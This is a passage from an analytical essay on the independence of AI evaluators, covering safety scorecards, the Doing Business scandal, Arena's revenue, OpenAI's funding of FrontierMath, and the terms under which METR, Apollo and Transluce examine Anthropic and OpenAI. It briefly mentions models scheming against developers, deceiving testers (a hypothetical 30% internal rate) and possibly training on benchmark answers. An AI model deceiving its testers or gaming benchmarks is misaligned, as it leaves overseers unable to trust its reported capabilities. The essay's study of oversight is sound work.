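The AI Safety Index's indicators allow a rough check of Holmström and Milgrom's theory. One indicator, already in the previous edition, covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether an AI model makes people better at causing serious harm. These trials take time and money, and no company had run one for the model graded in summer 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks. The theory would predict this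 pattern if readers notice documents more easily than tests.

Even the new documents may have little to do with the scorecards. The institute links them to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, which is one of the indicators. But Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and the reviewers noticed a change of attitude afterwards. No scorecard has a comparison group of similar companies that nobody graded, so nobody can separate the scorecards' effect from these other causes.

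### What companies say against being scored

Of the 23 companies contacted for the transparency index in 2025, seven declined and others didn't answer. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was wrong for a company that sells to businesses. The results weaken that last objection, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and their customers have reason to ask what went into a model.

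Google objects that if it published how much computing power it used, along with other details, competitors could work out its methods and attackers might find weaknesses. IBM answered every question about data and computing power, so disclosure is possible, but its $10 million model gives competitors little worth copying, so IBM gave up less than Google would. The objection is stronger for computing power than for facts like what data a company took from its users, who have their own reasons to know. Google also described how it protects its models from theft, so it doesn't consider every security question too dangerous to answer.

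One objection is that a company may do more than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company ought to commit publicly to the practices they look for. That is a reasonable standard for frameworks, but it doesn't support reading Anthropic's 34% as a measure of how safe the company is.

Chinese companies can object on different grounds, since Chinese law shapes safety practice there more than voluntary promises do. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but this adjusts for the difference only partly. It still advises Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish safety frameworks, and it says that Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades largely reflect the rules they work under.

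Critics also object to the values built into a scorecard. An early reader of AI Lab Watch complained that it seemed to mark developers down for releasing their models' weights, even though experts disagree about whether open release does more harm than good. People who build scorecards can't avoid such choices, but they can list them separately so that readers who disagree can leave them out.

### The precedent of Doing Business

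The World Bank's experience shows what can happen when those being ranked have power over the ranker. From 2003 to 2019 its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries, eventually 190 of them, by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to move Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

The Bank suspended the report in 2020 because of irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021 after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators found that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. The investigators also found changes that favoured Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition. Kristalina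 Georgieva, the Bank's former chief executive, rejected the findings about her own role.

*Doing Business* mostly recorded rules as written, a weakness the AI scorecards share. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures for how long procedures such as getting a construction permit should take with the times firms reported in surveys, and found little relation between the two.

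The governments in the ranking were also the Bank's shareholders. AI companies have no such power over the scorecards, though there are smaller ties. Besides SaferAI's work for G42, Percy Liang of the transparency index co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the European code that some of the rated companies have signed. Liang and Bommasani both disclosed these roles.

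The World Bank could establish what had happened to China's ranking because it still had the original data and could recalculate the ranking. Outsiders could also recalculate SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index, which publish their scores item by item, but not the AI Safety Index. If somebody changed one reviewer's F to a D-, the public and the reviewer would see only a slightly higher average. Publishing every grade without the reviewers' names would protect their privacy and still let each of them check that their own grades were there.

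## Who pays and gives access to evaluators of AI developers

The lawyers who investigated *Doing Business* could read the World Bank's internal documents. Nobody has examined the internal documents of the organisations that evaluate AI developers in the same way. Contracts, disclosures and company statements show who pays an evaluator or could deny it access, but not whether this has ever changed a score. Jiang and colleagues could measure how payment affected bond grades because Moody's and S&P began charging borrowers in different years. No similar comparison exists yet for AI evaluation.

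### Arena's customers

On 16 September 2025, Arena launched its first paid service, AI Evaluations, which sells detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. The service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). These figures don't separate out revenue from companies that Arena ranks.

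Labs pay Arena by the number of contests, votes and questions, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more. Singh and colleagues recommended a cap on how many model variants a lab can test privately, which Arena hasn't adopted and which could reduce its sales.

Arena has promised to stay "rigorous, neutral, and community-driven", but the site's design protects readers more than the promise does. Outsiders cast the votes, so Arena's staff can't simply decide to raise a customer's grade, as a credit analyst could. They could still favour a customer through the rules for showing and retiring models.

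The commercial argument for trusting Arena is that its rankings would soon lose their value if labs could buy them. Labs quote their Arena ranks in launch announcements because readers believe them, and if readers stopped, the labs would have less reason to pay Arena. Credit agencies had the same reason to protect their reputations before 2008. The argument is strongest against favours that outsiders would notice, and a change of method that added seven points to a score, the leader's margin in November 2026, would be hard to notice.

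Arena has had no direct competitor since Yupp, the only other start-up of its kind, closed in March 2026. A lab that dislikes its rank can't threaten to move to a rival leaderboard, as borrowers could with credit ratings once Fitch had grown. But it can spend its money on firms such as Mercor and Surge, which pay people to judge models' answers. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that Arena competes with them "for the same dollar".

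Some of Arena's owners have stakes in companies it ranks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena, OpenAI and Mistral, and Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica also co-founded Databricks, which has released its own models.

To test whether payment affects ranks, an outsider would need to know which labs pay and when each started. Even then, a lab's scores rising after it started paying wouldn't prove favouritism, because labs buy the service to improve their models. The outsider would also have to compare Arena's ranking with evidence that Arena doesn't control, such as votes that someone else collected on the same models' answers.

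### OpenAI's money in FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

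OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. OpenAI may have used more computing power in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap between the December and April scores isn't evidence of cheating. If o3 had memorised the answers, the released version would probably have reproduced them too.

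Epoch has since kept some solutions from OpenAI, which allows a better check of whether access to the problems helped OpenAI's model. In January 2026 it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had seen. If OpenAI had trained on the 28, the model should have done better on those. The unseen problems may have been easier, though, which could be tested by checking whether other companies' models, which had seen neither group, also did better on them.

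The FrontierMath case involved a serious conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it raised a score. The harm came from the secrecy, because for six weeks readers had no reason to ask whether one developer had seen the answers.

### Permission to publish

Evaluators who take no money from a developer still need its permission to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit their work for OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also had to keep confidential whatever they learned from an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract. OpenAI could therefore hide both an unwelcome finding and its power to do so. It gave up part of that secrecy by publishing the extracts.

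OpenAI offered to pay all its testers in cash or free use of its models, and some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results. But a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about criticizing the company, whatever the terms of the current contract.

Outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company is using a model internally. Apollo isn't neutral, since it wants the deeper access it recommends, but its point about timing doesn't depend on its motives, because a tester who arrives in the last weeks can't see what happened during training.

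### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they got company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions, which it says will be narrow.

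METR had worked under weaker terms until then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review, which covered one section of its August risk report, or redact any part of the review. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and asked only for minor changes. But they had seen only the internal version of the report, so they knew few secrets that Anthropic might have wanted to remove.

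Anthropic redacted much more when METR saw more. For eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded them, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

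Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up, a plausible reason that people worried about an AI race might accept. But in this assessment Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, which covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to learn. Such a clause could hide an embarrassing number as well as a trade secret. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

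The main problem METR found was a favourable choice of words. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

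The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's own later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could hardly show whether the true value was above or below two.

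No reader of the public report could have found this. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, who take such reports on trust, would have read "not yet" without knowing how close the estimate was.

Before the November review, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit.

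METR published a correction of Anthropic's report, which suggests it can act as a check to some degree. But the correction was mild, and METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR found something that might stop a release. Other companies can also end METR's access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so METR depends on the goodwill of most of the companies it might need to criticise.

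Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standard better than the operational one, since its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also names as an evaluator, is a business partner that helps companies adopt Anthropic's models.

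### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish their findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a delay pushes a finding past a model's release, customers and regulators can't use it to decide whether to accept the model, though the delay may hide little in the long run.

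The most detailed terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The terms leave OpenAI several ways to limit what the public learns:

- OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It could use those grounds to keep out a critic.
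- OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal can't stay secret.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The rule about internal models could hide the most, because the strongest models are often internal. If an internal model deceived its testers in 30% of trials and a released model did so in 3%, Transluce could publish only the 3% figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, so somebody outside the company's management would see the 30% figure, but the public might not learn of it unless OpenAI released the model.

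Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months under somewhat different terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. It also lets the company keep quiet about problems that staff know about but nobody has written down, although Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

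Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, by contrast produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that its client might buy is in an odd position to audit that client.

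Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a test is hard when the evidence stays inside the company, and a second evaluator can't check METR's conclusions about Anthropic unless Anthropic gives it access too.

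### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed safety commitments with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

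Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company hires an auditor of its choice and will presumably pay it, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false passes. Gujarat's regulator at least received every report, but none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its audit or send it to the government.

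OpenAI already counts its four agreements towards the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. The December deadline may change very little for those two companies. It could matter more for the others, but a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the auditor has seen anything.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who selects the evaluator | What the public can learn |
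|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's paid evaluations | Labs and other customers, by use | Models that customers submit, some unreleased | The customer | Public ranks, but private results stay with the customer |
| FrontierMath at its launch | OpenAI | Epoch ran the benchmark, and OpenAI had most of the solutions | OpenAI commissioned Epoch | Scores, but not the funder until December 2024 |
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | Usually models close to release | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI approves in writing |
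| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | No fee, but free use of models | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic | METR's conclusions, with evidence redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Findings on released models, subject to redaction |
| White House accord auditors | Probably each company | Not specified | Each company | No publication required |

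METR and Transluce have refused fees, which removes the pressure that credit rating agencies faced from the borrowers who paid them. But in every row of the table, the developer still selects the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. None of these arrangements has the random assignment or central payment that Gujarat tried. The accord doesn't require companies to name their auditors, so outsiders may not be able to tell in January whether a company chose METR or a consultancy that also sells the company's products.
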